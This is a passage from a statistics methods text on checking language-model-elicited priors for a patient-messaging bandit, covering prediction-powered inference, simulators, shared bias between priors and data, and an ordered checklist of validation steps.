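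The correction makes the method valid. Treating predicted outcomes as observed can bias both regression coefficients and their estimated uncertainty, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that it leads researchers to plan studies that are too small. The correction removes the model's bias because the people with and without real outcomes come from the same population, a requirement stated in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026). Fifty volunteers would not meet this requirement. The standard formula would not work for fifty patients picked by a bandit either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume earlier results did not influence who was sampled, though extensions for bandit data exist.

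### Simulators that do not share the prior

A simulator is easy to misuse because it can supply a reward for any action, including forbidden ones. If the same language model writes the prior and the simulated rewards, the test measures only the model's self-consistency. Using a second model is not much safer if the two models share errors. The chemotherapy bandit had a related problem, because the models that would have informed its prior also supplied its rewards. Berdica and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap for one of their two text rewards by computing the scores without a language model.

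Lee and colleagues built a simulator with five groups of users and five messages, each best for a different group. The right message earns a reward 40% of the time and any other message 15%, so choosing by group doubles the reward compared with choosing at random. Their doubly robust estimate of the gain was 104%, while the true gain was 100%. They acknowledge that they built the effect they were looking for into the simulator, so they repeated their main findings on public data with software they had not written.

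A simulator can show how much a wrong prior would worsen results, but it cannot establish that a prior is right, because the designer decides what is true in the simulation. The programme could keep the prior for the tally message centred at 0.6, simulate true reply rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and count the replies lost in each case.

| Test | What it needs | If nobody ever took the action |
|---|---|---|
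| Error on held-out records | Past outcomes of the action | Gives no result |
| Inverse propensity | A log with known chances | Counts the missing reward as zero |
| Doubly robust | The same, and predictions fixed in advance | Returns the prior's own prediction |
| Replay | A log of equally likely random actions | Skips the action every time |
| Prediction-powered inference | Real outcomes for a random sample | Has nothing to correct the predictions with |
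| Hidden action | Outcomes of a similar action | Tests only the similar action |
| Independent simulator | Assumptions from another source | Returns the designer's assumption |

### When the data share the bias

Agreement between a prior and the data is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. In the earlier example, nurses sent the tally mostly to eager patients, so it seemed to raise replies from 38% to 62% when it had no effect. A language model trained on reports from similar programmes might well predict the same figures. The mixture would then give the prior more weight, the gate would accept it, and more records of the same kind would strengthen the false conclusion. In discussing discrimination, Zou and Liu warn that a prior biased in the same direction as the data passes their checks. They advise against using elicited priors for coefficients that bear on fairness unless someone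 who knows the field has reviewed the model's written reasons.

Random assignment would expose the nurses' effect, but it doesn't help when the reward itself is misleading. Lee and colleagues simulated a quick reward that correlated at 0.77 with the real outcome for individual users, yet ranked the five messages in the opposite order. A policy that maximised the quick reward did 50% worse on the real outcome than random choice. Comparing each message's average quick reward with its average real outcome can reveal this problem, but the result is uncertain when there are only a few messages. In their own system of five messages, the correlation between these averages was −0.80, with an interval too wide to be conclusive.

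### An order for the checks

The cheap checks come first here, and several of them can end the process early.

1. Compare the reward with the outcome that matters, message by message. If the messages with the most replies clearly go with the fewest doses taken, choose another reward.
2. Save the prompt, the exact model version and the answers before looking at any results. Start again if the model changes.
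3. Ask again with the names hidden, and then with neutral names and shuffled descriptions. If the prior barely moves, it does not depend on what the programme told the model, and a prior centred on zero will do as well.
4. Ask about past messages with known reply rates, ideally at least 19 of them, and widen the intervals to fit the errors.
5. List every combination of patient and message that had no chance of appearing in the records. Records alone cannot test the prior for these.
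6. For everything else, compare the elicited prior with one centred on zero whose scale comes from the data. Use more than one measure of error, and add replay and a doubly robust estimate if the log is randomised.
7. Simulate rewards that contradict the prior, and reduce its weight until the programme could afford the loss.
8. Where it is safe, send each message to a small random sample of patients and use their replies to correct the predictions.
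9. For an action that nobody may try, hide the results of the most similar permitted one and see how well the model predicts them. Then have a clinician read the model's reasons, and label the estimate as untested wherever someone uses it.
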